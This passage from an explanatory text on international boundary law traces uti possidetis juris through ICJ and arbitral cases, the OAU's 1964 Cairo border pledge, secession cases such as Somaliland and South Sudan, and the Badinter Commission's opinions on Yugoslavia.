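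Similar testimony failed a little further east. Villagers from Douna said that their track work had ended at a baobab tree near the pool of Selba, and Mali asked for a frontier through the tree. The judges accepted that such work was good evidence in general. But order 2728 AP did not mention Douna, so they could not use the limits of Douna's land to interpret the order.

### Where the evidence ran out

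The chamber could not simply reject a claim for lack of proof, as a court usually can, because the two governments had asked it for a boundary line. Mali's failure to prove its line would not have proved Burkina Faso's.

The parties had not authorised the judges to decide *ex aequo et bono*, that is, to set the law aside in favour of what seems fair. The judges also ruled out using equity to contradict the law or go beyond it. They would use equity only *infra legem* (within the law), as a way of interpreting the rules that already apply.

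The ICJ divided two pools equally between Burkina Faso and Mali, according to the Court's summary of its judgment in *Case Concerning the Frontier Dispute (Burkina Faso/Republic of Mali)* (1986). The final line gives each state half of the pool of Soum because no colonial text specified how to divide it. At In Abao, the parties agreed that the 1922 boundary touched the pool but not whether it crossed it. The judges ordered equal halves there too, and left the parties and three experts to work out which two points on the banks would produce them.

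Elsewhere the judges made similar choices without calling them equity. They did not know how far the land of two of the four villages had extended in 1935, so they ran the line two kilometres south of the present-day settlements on or near the sites. They could not tell whether "Koubo" meant a village called Kobou or a hamlet called Kobo, four kilometres away, so they gave both to Mali. From there the line runs straight for about 46 kilometres to a point south of the pool of Toussougou. No map from the time of the order showed that pool, and the judges identified it using a 1973 survey of water resources. Nobody ever found the pool of Kétiouaire, which the order gave as the next landmark.

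The letter of February 1935 gave a latitude and longitude for only one point. The judges trusted these coordinates less than any other evidence in the file, because an official had almost certainly read them off an inaccurate map. Where the coordinates conflicted with hills and pools, the judges followed the hills and pools. The turning point that the chamber fixed near Toussougou has the same latitude as the one in the letter but lies about nine kilometres further east.

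From this evidence the judges found the order in which the boundary passed certain villages and pools, and which side of it most of them were on. They largely supplied the distances, the straight segments and the equal halves themselves, though they had some support for the straight segments because French maps of the period usually drew district limits that way. This is a fair amount of drafting under a rule that is supposed only to freeze existing boundaries. The French archives were less precise than the metaphor of the photograph suggests.

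The judgment had two limits. Niger had taken no part in the case, so the judgment did not stop it from claiming land west of the point where the judges ended the line. People in the area also often farmed fields far from their villages, sometimes across the old boundary. The judges held that these farming rights did not affect the boundary's position, and noted that the two states had agreed in 1964 to preserve them according to regional custom.

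### Lines drawn from Spanish papers

Arbitrators in Spanish America had faced the same shortage of evidence long before, and some had clearer permission to deal with it. In 1881 Colombia and Venezuela asked the Spanish Crown to decide, as a judge of law, which territory had belonged to the viceroyalty and which to the captaincy-general in 1810. Five years later they agreed that where the documents were unclear, the arbitrator could draw the line that seemed closest to the documents. María Cristina, the queen regent, gave the award in March 1891. The parties had consented in advance to any invention in it, whereas the chamber of 1986 had to justify its own inventions as interpretation.

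The two republics then disagreed about how to carry out the award. Colombia wanted to occupy the land it had won wherever the line was already clear, but Venezuela wanted to wait until commissioners had marked the whole frontier. The Swiss Federal Council ruled for Colombia in 1922. It explained that the republics had agreed to treat regions Spain never occupied as legally occupied from the beginning, provided royal decrees had attached them to a province.

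Moore's study of the treaties casts doubt on the common consent. The fiction that empty land is legally occupied is also more useful against outsiders than between two republics that claim the same forest, because each can call itself the legal occupant. They still need a decree or an arbitrator to divide the forest.

Honduras and Nicaragua gave their arbitrator more discretion. Under their 1894 treaty, each republic owned the territory that had formed its province at independence, and possession alone proved nothing. The treaty also allowed compensation between the two sides to reach a well-defined natural boundary. A joint commission agreed on the western part of the line. For the rest, King Alfonso XIII of Spain chose the mouth of the River Coco at Cape Gracias a Dios in 1906, citing historical right, equity and geography. Of the four Spanish American decisions, this one seems to rely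 least on any single colonial document. Nicaragua later refused to accept the award, but the ICJ held in 1960 that it was valid and binding.

The judges in the El Salvador–Honduras case of 1992 had many documents, but few described the limits of the Spanish provinces. Others were deeds in which colonial officials had granted measured areas of common land to indigenous communities. A land judge could act only within his own province, so the edge of a community's land was some evidence of where the province ended. The chamber used the deeds much as the judges of 1986 had used track work, as a sign of where officials thought their authority ended.

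El Salvador also argued that it was crowded and needed land, but the judges did not move the inherited line for that reason. Along one stretch that the deeds did not cover, they relied on equity within the law and on a boundary the two countries had negotiated in 1869 but never ratified. The colonial records for the islands of the Gulf of Fonseca were so confused that the judges looked at how the new states had behaved after independence. They gave Meanguera to El Salvador largely because it had governed the island without protest from Honduras.

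The 1992 judges also accepted that a state can lose inherited land by acquiescing for long enough in its neighbour's possession. A line fixed at the critical date can therefore still move if one government acts as if it lay elsewhere and the other does not object, which fits poorly with the idea that the clock stopped on that date.

### Gabon and Equatorial Guinea in 2025

Gabon and Equatorial Guinea asked the ICJ only which legal titles had force between them, so that they could settle the boundary themselves on that basis, according to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 May 2025* (2025). International Law Blog's *The Notion of Title* (2025) explains that Gabon recognised only two documents as titles, a Franco-Spanish convention of 1900 and a text that the two presidents had supposedly signed at Bata in 1974. Gabon could produce only copies of the Bata text, and the judges found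 by fourteen votes to one that it was not a binding treaty. Neither government had mentioned it in more than twenty years of negotiations about the matters it was meant to have settled.

This left the convention of 1900 to govern the land boundary. In the Utamboni River area, Spain had held censuses and run schools and courts south of the convention's line, and France had protested. In the Kie River area, two colonial governors had adopted a provisional line in 1919, after malfunctioning chronometers spoiled an earlier survey. The ICJ held unanimously that neither episode had changed the boundary under the convention's procedure. Spain's administration south of the line fits the second situation in paragraph 63, in which title prevails over administration. The three disputed islets fit the third, since no treaty covered them and the judges relied on Spain's uncontested conduct.

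Uti possidetis juris decided none of this, and it was not needed for the land boundary. That line had separated a French colony from a Spanish one, so it was already international, like Czechoslovakia's outer frontiers. As in 1986, the judges still look first for a title at the date of independence and only then ask what administration adds to it.

Judge Xue thought that a case about decolonisation naturally raised uti possidetis, but accepted that Equatorial Guinea's final submissions kept it out. Judge Yusuf agreed with the result but objected to the reasoning, because the Court had again applied nineteenth-century European doctrines to African territory. He would have relied on the convention of 1900 alone. His objection has some force for the islets, where the Court asked whether Spain had behaved like a sovereign. It is harder to apply to the mainland, since the convention he preferred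 was itself an agreement between two colonial powers.

### Guyana and Venezuela

The rule is less central to *Guyana v. Venezuela*, which is still before the Court. Guyana brought the case on 29 March 2018, according to Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Public hearings on the Merits of the case concerning the Arbitral Award*, and asked the judges to confirm an award of 3 October 1899 that fixed the boundary between Venezuela and what was then British Guiana. Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *127th Anniversary of the Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899* (2026) traces the country's position through the 1897 treaty that set up the arbitration, the award itself, and a 1905 agreement in which Britain and Venezuela accepted the boundary as marked on the ground. On that view, the frontier was international for more than sixty years before Guyana's independence, and Guyana inherited it as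 Gabon inherited its mainland boundary, without needing uti possidetis juris.

Venezuela's argument is the one that resembles uti possidetis. Its 1999 constitution defines the national territory as that of the captaincy-general before 19 April 1810, subject to treaties and arbitral awards that are not void. Colonial title would matter only if the judges first found the 1899 award void. Even then, Venezuela would face the objection that Brazil raised against its own neighbours, because Spanish decrees did not bind the Dutch or the British, just as they had not bound Portugal.

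The merits hearings ended on 11 May 2026, and Jamaica Observer's *Guyana reaffirms confidence in International Court of Justice* (2026) said the ruling was expected early in the new year. Silva (2026), in *Venezuela Again Rejects Guyana Border Court*, noted in late November that the Court had given no date. De La Cruz (2026), in *Venezuela reaffirms historic defense of Guayana Esequiba and disowns interference*, reports that Venezuela's government has rejected both the award and any decision by the ICJ, and has called instead for direct negotiations under the 1966 Geneva Agreement. ExxonMobil's president in Guyana told Kaieteur News, in *Exxon ready to explore north-west Stabroek after ICJ ruling* (2026), that after the judgment the company would be ready to explore the parts of its offshore block that the dispute has closed to it.

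## Africa in 1964: a pledge to respect existing borders

At a summit in Cairo in July 1964, Africa's heads of state pledged to respect existing borders. Six years earlier, African nationalists had wanted to get rid of those borders. The judges who drew the line between Burkina Faso and Mali in 1986 believed that the heads of state had adopted uti possidetis juris at the Cairo summit.

### From Accra to Addis Ababa

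In December 1958 the All-African People's Conference met in Accra, the capital of newly independent Ghana. Most delegates represented parties, trade unions and nationalist movements, and many came from territories that were still colonies. The Somali judge Abdulqawi Yusuf quotes their resolution on frontiers in *Separate Opinion of Judge Yusuf*, written in 2013 for a case between Burkina Faso and Niger. The resolution denounced "the artificial frontiers drawn by imperialist powers", objected above all to lines that cut through ethnic groups, and demanded "the abolition or the adjustment of such frontiers" before long.

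Abolishing borders and adjusting them are different plans. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's leader, wanted African states to unite, after which the borders between them would hardly matter. Somalia wanted adjustment, which meant keeping separate states and redrawing their frontiers to fit the people who lived along them. The delegates at Accra did not have to choose between these plans, because few of them were in government yet.

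By May 1963 enough governments were independent to found the Organization of African Unity (OAU) at Addis Ababa. Arconada-Ledesma (2021), in *La mediación de la Organización de la Unidad Africana durante los conflictos*, quotes a bitter exchange from that meeting. Somalia's president, Aden Abdullah Osman, said that Ethiopia had taken a large part of Somali territory against the wishes of its inhabitants. He said his government did not want more territory, only to see self-determination applied. Ethiopia's prime minister, Aklilu Habte-Wold, answered that there was no record in history of a Somali state or nation, and asked what Somalia wanted, if not more land.

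In Article III of the OAU's Charter, the members affirmed "respect for the sovereignty and territorial integrity of each State", but they did not say how to determine each state's borders. The Egyptian lawyer Boutros Boutros-Ghali, later Secretary-General of the United Nations, regretted that they had left out uti possidetis. In a passage that Yusuf quotes, he guessed that they had feared losing unanimity or being accused of ratifying the Treaty of Berlin, the 1885 agreement in which European powers set rules for claiming land in Africa. Within a year of the Charter's adoption, Morocco and Algeria had fought over territory, as had Somalia and Ethiopia.

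### The Cairo resolution, clause by clause

The heads of state met in Cairo from 17 to 21 July 1964 and adopted the OAU's *AHG/Res. 16(I) Border Disputes Among African States* (1964). It has six introductory clauses and two short operative ones.

They began by calling border problems "a grave and permanent factor" of dissension. The word "permanent" suggests that they did not expect to solve these problems soon.

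Next they declared that they were conscious of "extra-African manoeuvres aimed at dividing African States". They named nobody, but most of them probably thought of Katanga. This mining province had broken away from the Congo with Belgian help in July 1960, less than two weeks after independence. Moise Tshombe, who had led the secession, had just become the Congo's prime minister. Several heads of state objected to his coming to Cairo, and according to *Organization of African Unity* (1968), his government then announced that it would not take part.

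They also worried that South Africa might try to annex Basutoland, Bechuanaland and Swaziland, three British possessions close to independence. In another of the OAU's *Resolutions Adopted by the First Ordinary Session of the Assembly* (1964), they sought a United Nations guarantee for the territory of all three. These fears were reasonable, but the clause about manoeuvres also made it easier to dismiss a demand for a new border as foreign meddling, whatever the people making it wanted.

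In the third clause, the leaders described the borders of African states on the day of independence as "a tangible reality". At Accra the delegates had called the same borders artificial. A border can be both, and the leaders at Cairo argued only that the borders existed, not that they were just or that the colonial powers had drawn them lawfully. Even this was doubtful for some borders. The frontier between Mali and Upper Volta, for example, depended partly on the pool of Kétiouaire, which was missing.

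The fourth clause refers to a Committee of Eleven that was studying ways to strengthen African unity. This was relevant to borders because Nkrumah was arguing that border disputes would disappear under a union government. The summit sent his proposal for such a government to the OAU's specialised commissions for further study. Yusuf thinks the clause preserved some of the older vision, since it left open the possibility that closer union would one day make the borders less important.

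The fifth clause calls for peaceful settlement "within a strictly African framework". Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia liked to describe disputes among members as a family affair. Somalia had reason to be less keen because, as Arconada-Ledesma points out, it hoped to find more support outside the continent. The summit also approved a protocol for a Commission of Mediation, Conciliation and Arbitration. Cervenka, in *The Settlement of Disputes Among Members of the Organisation of African Unity*, notes that the protocol's drafters left out any reference to the International Court of Justice and that the commission never dealt with a dispute. Heads of state handled disputes in person instead.

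In the last introductory clause, the leaders recalled that they had promised in the Charter to respect one another's territorial integrity, and in the first operative clause they repeated that promise. They made a new commitment only in the final clause, where they declared that every member promised "to respect the borders existing on their achievement of national independence".

The 1964 pledge specifies a date for the borders, that of each country's independence, which the Charter did not. It gives no method for locating a border and does not prevent two governments from agreeing to move one. The date also does not apply to every member. Ethiopia, a founding member of the OAU and the country most interested in the pledge, had never been a colony and so had no date of independence.

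### Why Somalia and Morocco objected

Both countries had *irredentist claims*, meaning claims to neighbouring land because a state's own people live there or because the state once held it. Somalia based its claim on people, since Somalis lived in the Ogaden region of Ethiopia, in northern Kenya and in French Somaliland, now Djibouti, as well as in the republic. In a statement that opens Issa-Salwe's *The Cold War Fallout*, Osman argues that the entire length of the colonial lines crossed the pastures of Somali nomads, and that no other African nation was so completely divided from its own people.

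Borders divided many other peoples too. Cervenka mentions the Ewe, who were split between Ghana, Togo and Dahomey (now Benin). But the Ewe had no state of their own seeking to unite them, so Osman's claim that Somalia was a special case had some substance.

Somalia also denied that its borders with Ethiopia were legally valid. Ethiopia replied that an Anglo-Ethiopian treaty of 1897 had settled the northern border and that only the eastern one was open to discussion. Haile Selassie gave his answer on self-determination in October 1965, in a joint statement with India's president. The statement said the principle should apply to colonies that were not yet independent, and not to parts of independent states (quoted in Touval, 1967, *The Organization of African Unity and African Borders*). India had Kashmir in mind, but the answer applied equally to the Ogaden.

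Morocco based its claim on history, arguing that colonial powers had broken up an older, larger Morocco that included Mauritania, the Spanish colony of Río de Oro and a stretch of the Algerian Sahara that Cervenka describes as bigger than the kingdom itself. France had drawn much of the border between Algeria and Morocco for its own convenience while it ruled both, so a pledge to respect the borders that existed at independence would confirm France's choice.

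Morocco also had a secret agreement from July 1961, in which Ferhat Abbas, the head of Algeria's provisional government, accepted that the two countries would negotiate the border once Algeria was free. The Cairo pledge did not cancel that agreement, because states could still move a border by consent. But it allowed Algeria to refuse with the backing of other African states.

Historians and lawyers give different accounts of how Somalia and Morocco responded to the pledge. Yusuf writes that they were the only states to vote against it, but he cites no record of the vote, and the OAU's published text does not give one. Other accounts mention an absence and reservations, but these concern other occasions. Morocco stayed away from the founding conference at Addis Ababa in May 1963, not the Cairo summit. Touval refers to a Moroccan reservation whose text appeared in a Paris journal in the spring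 of 1964, before the Cairo summit. It must therefore concern something earlier, most likely Morocco's acceptance of the Charter.

Somalia's dissent is better documented, though most of the documents come from after the summit. Its National Assembly debated the pledge and passed its own resolution that autumn. The OAU's ministers reaffirmed the pledge in the *Resolution on Peace and Security in Africa* (1986), whose heading recorded a reservation by Somalia.

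Both governments clearly opposed the principle, but the claim that they cast the only two votes against it rests on Yusuf's account. Either way, the *Communique on the preservation of the sovereignty, territorial integrity, unity, and stability* (2026) of the African Union, which replaced the OAU in 2002, overstates support for the pledge by attributing it to all member states. At least two objected to it, and the Congo was absent.

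### Was the pledge uti possidetis juris?

In 1986, the judges of a chamber of the International Court of Justice thought that the Charter of the Organization of African Unity had contained the principle implicitly, in its words about territorial integrity, and that the heads of state had "deliberately defined and stressed" it at Cairo. In 2005, in a case between Benin and Niger, another chamber also found the principle in the African Union's founding treaty, which lists respect for the borders that existed at independence among its principles.

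Yusuf rejected this interpretation in 2013. He agreed with the court's decision on the boundary between Burkina Faso and Niger, but he wanted it to stop treating two principles as one. He pointed out that no official OAU or African Union document on borders mentions uti possidetis juris, and that, according to Boutros-Ghali, nobody expressly invoked the Spanish American precedent while drafting the Charter. He thought the governments knew about the rule but had different problems to deal with.

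By the 1960s, Africa had no land that an outside power could claim as *terra nullius*, so the rule no longer served its original purpose. Most African borders also didn't need a rule that turned provincial lines into international frontiers, because they were international already. Yusuf cites an estimate by the French geographer Michel Foucher that only about a quarter had been administrative boundaries inside one colonial empire. Most of the others came from treaties between colonial powers, or between a colonial power and Ethiopia or Liberia.

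Yusuf also distinguishes a promise to respect a border from a method for finding it. Uti possidetis juris includes a method, which is to look for the legal title under the old sovereign's law and prefer it to possession. The leaders at Cairo mentioned neither title nor possession. Yusuf says they put disputes in a "holding pattern", in which nobody may seize land while the parties look for a peaceful solution or wait for African unity to make the question less pressing. He adds that their refusal to redraw borders along ethnic lines did not mean they accepted colonial law as the source of their title.

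He argues persuasively that the words "territorial integrity" in the OAU's Charter do not contain uti possidetis juris, because the United Nations Charter uses the same words and nobody believes they contain it there.

In the invented valley between Northmark and Southmark, the Cairo pledge would work much like territorial integrity. It would forbid Southmark from sending in soldiers but would not decide which state the valley belonged to.

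The OAU's conduct also supports Yusuf. In the July 1986 resolution to which Somalia entered its reservation, five months before the chamber's judgment, the ministers encouraged members to negotiate over their common borders and mark them with beacons. They evidently did not think the pledge had already settled where those borders lay.

Still, the 1986 reading has more support than Yusuf allows. A government cannot respect the border "existing" on a given day without deciding where it was. It can look at what the colonial power had decreed or agreed to, or at who was administering the territory. The phrase "tangible reality" might suggest looking at who was administering it, which would be closer to Brazil's version of the rule than to the Spanish American one. But following possession would reward any official who had strayed over the line before independence, and states that distrusted their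 neighbours were unlikely to want that.

Yusuf's claim that the leaders did not accept colonial law is also weaker. A state that promises to respect a border France and Britain drew by treaty is relying on that treaty, even if its leaders dislike the people who signed it.

African governments have since adopted the court's Latin term. In *South Africa reaffirms commitment to Somalia's sovereignty and regional stability* (2025), South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO) refers to "the African Union's principle of uti possidetis" and explains it as the sanctity of inherited borders. Using the term doesn't show that these governments have accepted a rule about title, because the ministry's explanation fits Yusuf's reading of the pledge equally well.

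On balance, he seems right about what the leaders agreed to in 1964. The judges who decided the case between Burkina Faso and Mali in 1986 supplied the missing method, and it was the obvious one for two neighbours that had both belonged to French West Africa. They did not need to attribute it to the Cairo summit, because the two states had a written agreement.

### Biafra, Eritrea and South Sudan

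Secession is a harder case because the two readings raise different questions. Uti possidetis juris determines a new state's frontier but not who may form one. The Cairo pledge protects existing members, and Yusuf thinks the leaders meant it to discourage secession as well as annexation, although they did not use the word "secession".

| Territory | Old boundary it could claim | Did the parent state agree? | Result |
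|---|---|---|---|
| Biafra, from 1967 | Nigeria's Eastern Region | No | Nigeria defeated it in January 1970 |
| Eritrea, 1993 | The former Italian colony | Yes | Joined the OAU |
| South Sudan, 2011 | Sudan's southern provinces as they stood in 1956 | Yes | Joined the African Union |
| Somaliland, from 1991 | The former British protectorate | No | One UN member has recognised it |

Nigeria's Eastern Region declared independence as Biafra in May 1967. If Biafra had won the war, the region's boundaries could have served as its frontier, but they gave it no right to secede. Most OAU members refused to recognise it, which Cervenka attributes to fear that other regions would follow. Tanzania, Zambia, Ivory Coast and Gabon did recognise it. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, had proposed the pledge at Cairo, so he presumably did not think it settled every question about a state that was killing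 its own citizens.

Eritrea, as a former Italian colony, had a better claim to a border of its own, but by the time of the Cairo summit Ethiopia had annexed it as a province, and the OAU treated it as one for almost thirty years. In 1991 Eritrean rebels and their Ethiopian allies overthrew the government in Addis Ababa. The new Ethiopian leaders accepted a referendum, almost every voter chose independence, and the OAU admitted Eritrea in 1993.

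South Sudan had never been a separate colony. In their 2005 peace agreement, the Sudanese government and the southern rebels arranged a referendum for 2011 and adopted the line between north and south as it stood on 1 January 1956, the day Sudan became independent. This closely resembles uti possidetis juris applied to a provincial boundary, except that the parties chose the line by agreement and used the date of Sudan's independence, not South Sudan's. They could not agree on the border district of Abyei, which both countries still claim.

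A territory's claim to an old colonial boundary does not seem to predict what happened to it, though four cases are not many. South Sudan's claim was the weakest after Biafra's, yet it is now a member of the African Union. Eritrea and South Sudan both left with the consent of their parent states. This fits the idea that inherited borders are kept provisionally until the parties settle. But the result is not very reassuring, because both parent states consented only after decades of war.

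### Somaliland's five days

Britain's Somaliland protectorate became independent on 26 June 1960. On 1 July it united with the neighbouring territory that Italy had administered for the United Nations to form the Somali Republic. Somaliland's leaders declared the union over in May 1991, after the central government collapsed, and have run the territory since.

Supporters of Somaliland's independence use the language of the Cairo pledge. They say Somaliland achieved independence in June 1960 with a border and is asking only to have that border back. In their view, it is leaving a union rather than seceding, much as Senegal left the Mali Federation in August 1960, two months after the federation became independent.

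They add that the union was never legally sound. The two legislatures approved different texts in 1960, and the joint parliament did not pass a single act of union until the following January, when it backdated the act to 1 July 1960. *Somaliland UN Seat* (Aidied, 2026), published by a Somaliland outlet that favours independence, reports on a legal paper that uses these points to request a fresh review of the territory's status at the United Nations.

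The opposing argument depends on the word "their" in the pledge. Member states promised to respect the borders existing on *their* independence, and Somaliland was never a member. The member was the Somali Republic, which dates from 1 July 1960. Yusuf argues in general terms that the pledge protects the territory of the member state as it emerged from independence, rather than that of the old colony or a precolonial kingdom. He gives the union of the two Somalilands as an example of how such states came about. Defects in the act of union also count for less after thirty years in which both parts, and everyone else, treated Somalia as one country.

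Uti possidetis juris does little to settle whether Somaliland is a state. If it is, its border with the south is easy to identify, because that line was an international boundary between British and Italian territory before either became independent. Otherwise, Somaliland has no frontier to inherit. The dispute is over which of two independence dates, five days apart, counts.

The African organisations have consistently chosen the later date. In their 1991 *Resolution on Somalia*, the OAU's ministers called on the Somali National Movement, the rebel group that had taken over the north, to reverse its decision. An African Union mission that visited in 2005 was more sympathetic. It considered the case historically unique and suggested treating it separately from other secessions, but the member states did not follow its advice.

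On 26 December 2025, Israel became the first UN member to recognise Somaliland. The African Union Commission rejected the recognition the same day, citing the OAU's 1964 decision in a statement quoted in The New Times' *AU rejects any recognition of Somaliland*. On 6 January 2026, the Union's Peace and Security Council demanded that Israel revoke the recognition. It said that no outsider had standing to change a member's territory and that dialogue within Somalia was the only acceptable way forward. Somalia opposed the pledge in 1964 and still had a reservation to it in 1986, but now depends on it more than almost any other member.

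In its statement, South Africa distinguishes decolonisation, which restores sovereignty, from secession, which dismantles it, and warns of a domino effect. Somaliland's supporters could accept that distinction and say that their case restores sovereignty. They would also say that few other territories are likely to follow. Saxafi Media (2026), in *Somaliland’s Unresolved Status Exposes African Union’s Weakness in Conflict Resolution, Academic Argues*, summarises a plea by the academic Nana Kofi Ofori for the African Union to judge sovereignty disputes case by case.

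A rule limited to territories that were independent before they joined a union would cover very few places. But one of them is Zanzibar, which became independent in December 1963 and united with Tanganyika in April 1964. Tanzania therefore has a reason to worry about the precedent, even if Nigeria does not.

No second UN member appears to have followed Israel in recognising Somaliland. Somaliland's president, Abdirahman Mohamed Abdillahi, made his first state visit to Israel in June (Eichner, *'The thanks of six million Somaliland Muslims'*, 2026), and a delegation lobbied around the UN General Assembly in September (allAfrica, *En marge de l'Assemblée générale de l'ONU, le travail de lobbying*, 2026). *Somaliland Explained 2026* (The Rio Times, 2026) treats the United States' position as one of the most important factors in the outcome. In late November, the United States restated that it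 recognises Somalia's sovereignty over the whole country (Garowe Online, *U.S. Reaffirms Recognition of Somalia’s Sovereignty, Including Somaliland*, 2026).

Somaliland also does not control all the territory it claims. In 2023, local clan forces who prefer to remain part of Somalia drove its army out of the eastern town of Las Anod. Somaliland bases its claim to the town on the old protectorate boundary. If other governments accepted that claim, the people of Las Anod would be part of a state they had fought to stay out of.

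## Yugoslavia: the rule applied to a federation's internal boundaries

In 1991 many Serbs in Croatia faced much the same problem as the people of Las Anod. Croatia was leaving Yugoslavia, and they wanted to stay in it but lived on the Croatian side of the boundary. Serbs made up about 12 per cent of Croatia's population and 31 per cent of Bosnia-Herzegovina's. Croatia's boundary ran between republics of a federation, and no colonial power had drawn it, so lawyers had to decide whether uti possidetis juris applied to it.

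### Where the republics' boundaries came from

Yugoslavia had six republics: Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia-Herzegovina, Serbia, Montenegro and Macedonia. Serbia contained two autonomous provinces, Vojvodina in the north and Kosovo in the south.

The first Yugoslav state, founded in 1918, was a unitary kingdom whose government hoped to turn its peoples into one nation. Vidmar (2009), in *Democracy and State Creation in International Law*, describes how ministers divided it in 1922 into thirty-three districts that ignored ethnic lines. The king later replaced these with nine provinces called *banovinas*. In 1943, during the Second World War, Josip Broz Tito's partisans founded a federation instead. On 24 February 1945 the presidency of their provisional legislature fixed the boundaries of its republics, mostly by reviving older ones.

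| Republic | Territory assigned in 1945 |
|---|---|
| Slovenia | The old Dravska banovina |
| Croatia | The old Savska banovina, thirteen districts of Primorska banovina, and Dubrovnik |
| Bosnia-Herzegovina | The borders set at the Congress of Berlin in 1878 |
| Serbia | Its borders before the Balkan wars of 1912–13, plus districts taken from Bulgaria after the First World War |
| Montenegro | Its borders before the Balkan wars, plus Kotor, Berane, Plav and Gusinje |
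| Macedonia | Yugoslav land south of Kačanik and Ristovac |

Officials had to draw new lines in only three places: near Trieste, between Croatia and Vojvodina, and between Serbia and Macedonia. In each, they considered who lived where and followed rivers when they could. Tito told an audience in Zagreb that May that the boundaries were "not lines of separation, but of union".

Bartoš complains that the Communist Party's politburo drew these boundaries with little regard for ethnic factors. Vidmar answers that most of them were far older than the party. Both seem to be right, since the party chose which old boundaries to revive, and those did not necessarily follow ethnic divisions. The Bosnian border of 1878, for example, enclosed Muslims, Serbs and Croats.

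No boundaries could have put all the Serbs in one republic without including a great many other people. Serbian politicians had opposed a federation in the 1920s partly for this reason. As long as Yugoslavia existed, a Serb in Croatia lived in the same country as a Serb in Belgrade.

### Five judges and three questions

Slovenia and Croatia declared independence on 25 June 1991, suspended their declarations for three months, and confirmed them on 8 October. By then there was fighting in Croatia. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had called a peace conference on 27 August and created an Arbitration Commission of five judges as part of it. Lord Carrington, a former British foreign secretary, chaired the conference.

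*The European Community Arbitration Commission on Yugoslavia* (Craven, 1996) describes how the commission's five members were chosen. The Community named the presidents of the French, German and Italian constitutional courts, Robert Badinter, Roman Herzog and Aldo Corasaniti. Yugoslavia's federal presidency was supposed to name two more but could not agree on anyone, so the first three picked the heads of the Spanish and Belgian constitutional courts, Francisco Tomás y Valiente and Irène Petry. All five were experts on constitutions, and none came from Yugoslavia.

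The judges' work was arbitration only in a loose sense. States that go to arbitration normally agree on the dispute and promise to accept the award, but the judges answered questions from the conference, and nobody had to obey the answers. They sat in Paris, did not publish their rules of procedure, worked from documents, and refused requests for a hearing. Craven still regards their opinions as authoritative, because the judges were independent of the republics and tried to apply general international law. They were less independent of the Community's policy. Before they started, the Community had announced that it would never recognise changes to the internal boundaries unless the parties made them peacefully and by agreement, and Craven thinks the opinion on boundaries essentially followed that statement.

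On 20 November Carrington sent the Commission three questions. He wanted to know whether the republics were seceding from Yugoslavia or the federation was breaking up. The other two came from Serbia, which asked whether the Serbs in Croatia and Bosnia had a right to self-determination, and whether Serbia's boundaries with those two republics counted as frontiers in international law.

### Opinion 1: dissolution instead of secession

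Serbia argued that some republics had left and that Yugoslavia continued without them. Other republics said that the federation had dissolved and that all six were its equal successors.

In Opinion 1 of 29 November 1991, the Commission treated the existence of a state as a question of fact. It reasoned that a federation exists only if the federal bodies represent the member units and hold effective power. Four of the six republics had voted for or declared independence or sovereignty. The federal presidency, constitutional court and army no longer represented all the republics, thousands of people had died, and neither the federal authorities nor those of the republics could make a ceasefire hold. The Commission concluded that Yugoslavia was "in the process of dissolution". It left the republics to settle the consequences, including the division of federal property, which the successor states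 did not agree on until 2001.

This answer strongly affected the boundary question. If Croatia was seceding, Yugoslavia could invoke its own territorial integrity and bargain over how much land Croatia took with it. In a dissolution, there would soon be no parent state to bargain with, and all of Yugoslavia's territory would have to go to successor states. Canada's government later relied on this distinction when it argued that internal boundaries might automatically become international borders in a dissolution but not in a secession.

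The distinction between secession and dissolution is less firm than it sounds. Vidmar describes the breakup as a chain of secessions together with a constitutional breakdown, so one republic's departure could look like secession in June and like part of a dissolution by November. Radan records in *The Badinter Arbitration Commission and the Partition of Yugoslavia* (1997) that Macedonia's leaders had opposed Slovenia and Croatia leaving and wanted a loose confederation. Craven says that independence was more or less thrust upon Macedonia and Bosnia.

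A dissolution also doesn't determine who the successors are. The land has to go to someone, but that could be the six republics, the eight republics and provinces, or some other set of territories. The Commission assumed it would be the six republics.

### Opinion 2: rights for Serbs, but no new line

The Commission delivered Opinions 2 and 3 on 11 January 1992, four days before the Community recognised Slovenia and Croatia. By then, Serbs in Croatia and Bosnia had proclaimed autonomous republics and were seeking recognition for them.

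In Opinion 2 the judges admitted that international law did not spell out everything that follows from self-determination. But they were sure that, "whatever the circumstances", the right must not involve changing the frontiers that exist at independence unless the states concerned agree.

This would be hard to dispute if it referred to Yugoslavia's frontier with Greece or Bulgaria, where no one had proposed a change. But Serbia was asking about lines inside Yugoslavia, which were frontiers only if the answer to its other question was yes. The judges therefore used the conclusion of Opinion 3 as a reason in Opinion 2.

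The judges offered the Serbs rights instead of territory. Croatia and Bosnia had to give them every right that international conventions gave to minorities, and both had already accepted a draft convention containing such guarantees. The judges also inferred from the 1966 human rights covenants that every individual has a right to belong to the ethnic, religious or language community of their choice. They suggested that this might allow Serbs in Croatia and Bosnia to take the nationality they preferred, if the republics agreed.

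Pellet, in *The Opinions of the Badinter Arbitration Committee*, liked the idea of separating nationality from territory. A Serb in Croatia could have Serbian nationality and vote in Croatian local elections without affecting Croatia's sovereignty. He compared this arrangement to the new European citizenship in the Maastricht treaty.

Craven is less impressed with the law behind it. The covenants give self-determination to peoples, but the Commission turned it into a right of individuals. It also declared minority rights peremptory, meaning no treaty could override them, which hardly anyone had claimed before. No human rights convention at the time dealt specifically with minorities, so "every right" in such conventions amounted to little.

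The proposal was humane, but it required republics that were at war with one another, or close to it, to negotiate agreements about nationality. It also did not settle the Serbs' question of which state would govern the places where they lived.

### Opinion 3, premise by premise

The Commission answered the question about boundaries with four principles:

1. All states must respect Yugoslavia's external frontiers.
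2. The boundaries between Croatia and Serbia, between Bosnia and Serbia, and possibly between other neighbours, may change only by free agreement.
3. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the former boundaries become frontiers protected by international law.
4. A change made by force has no legal effect.

Yugoslavia's external frontiers caused no difficulty. Slovenia, for example, took over the borders with Italy and Austria. Those borders were already international, so this helps very little with the question of internal boundaries.

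The requirement of free agreement follows from other rules. Before independence, Yugoslav law prevented a republic from moving its boundary alone. After independence, international law would prevent this if the boundary had become a frontier. The argument therefore depends on the principle that former boundaries become frontiers, for which the judges gave three reasons: respect for the territorial status quo, uti possidetis as a general principle, and Yugoslavia's own constitution.

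Preserving the status quo is the weakest of these reasons. In June 1991 the status quo was a single Yugoslavia, so anyone who wanted to preserve it could have opposed independence. The argument supports the republics' boundaries only after someone has decided that the federation is gone and that the republics replace it.

#### The shortened quotation

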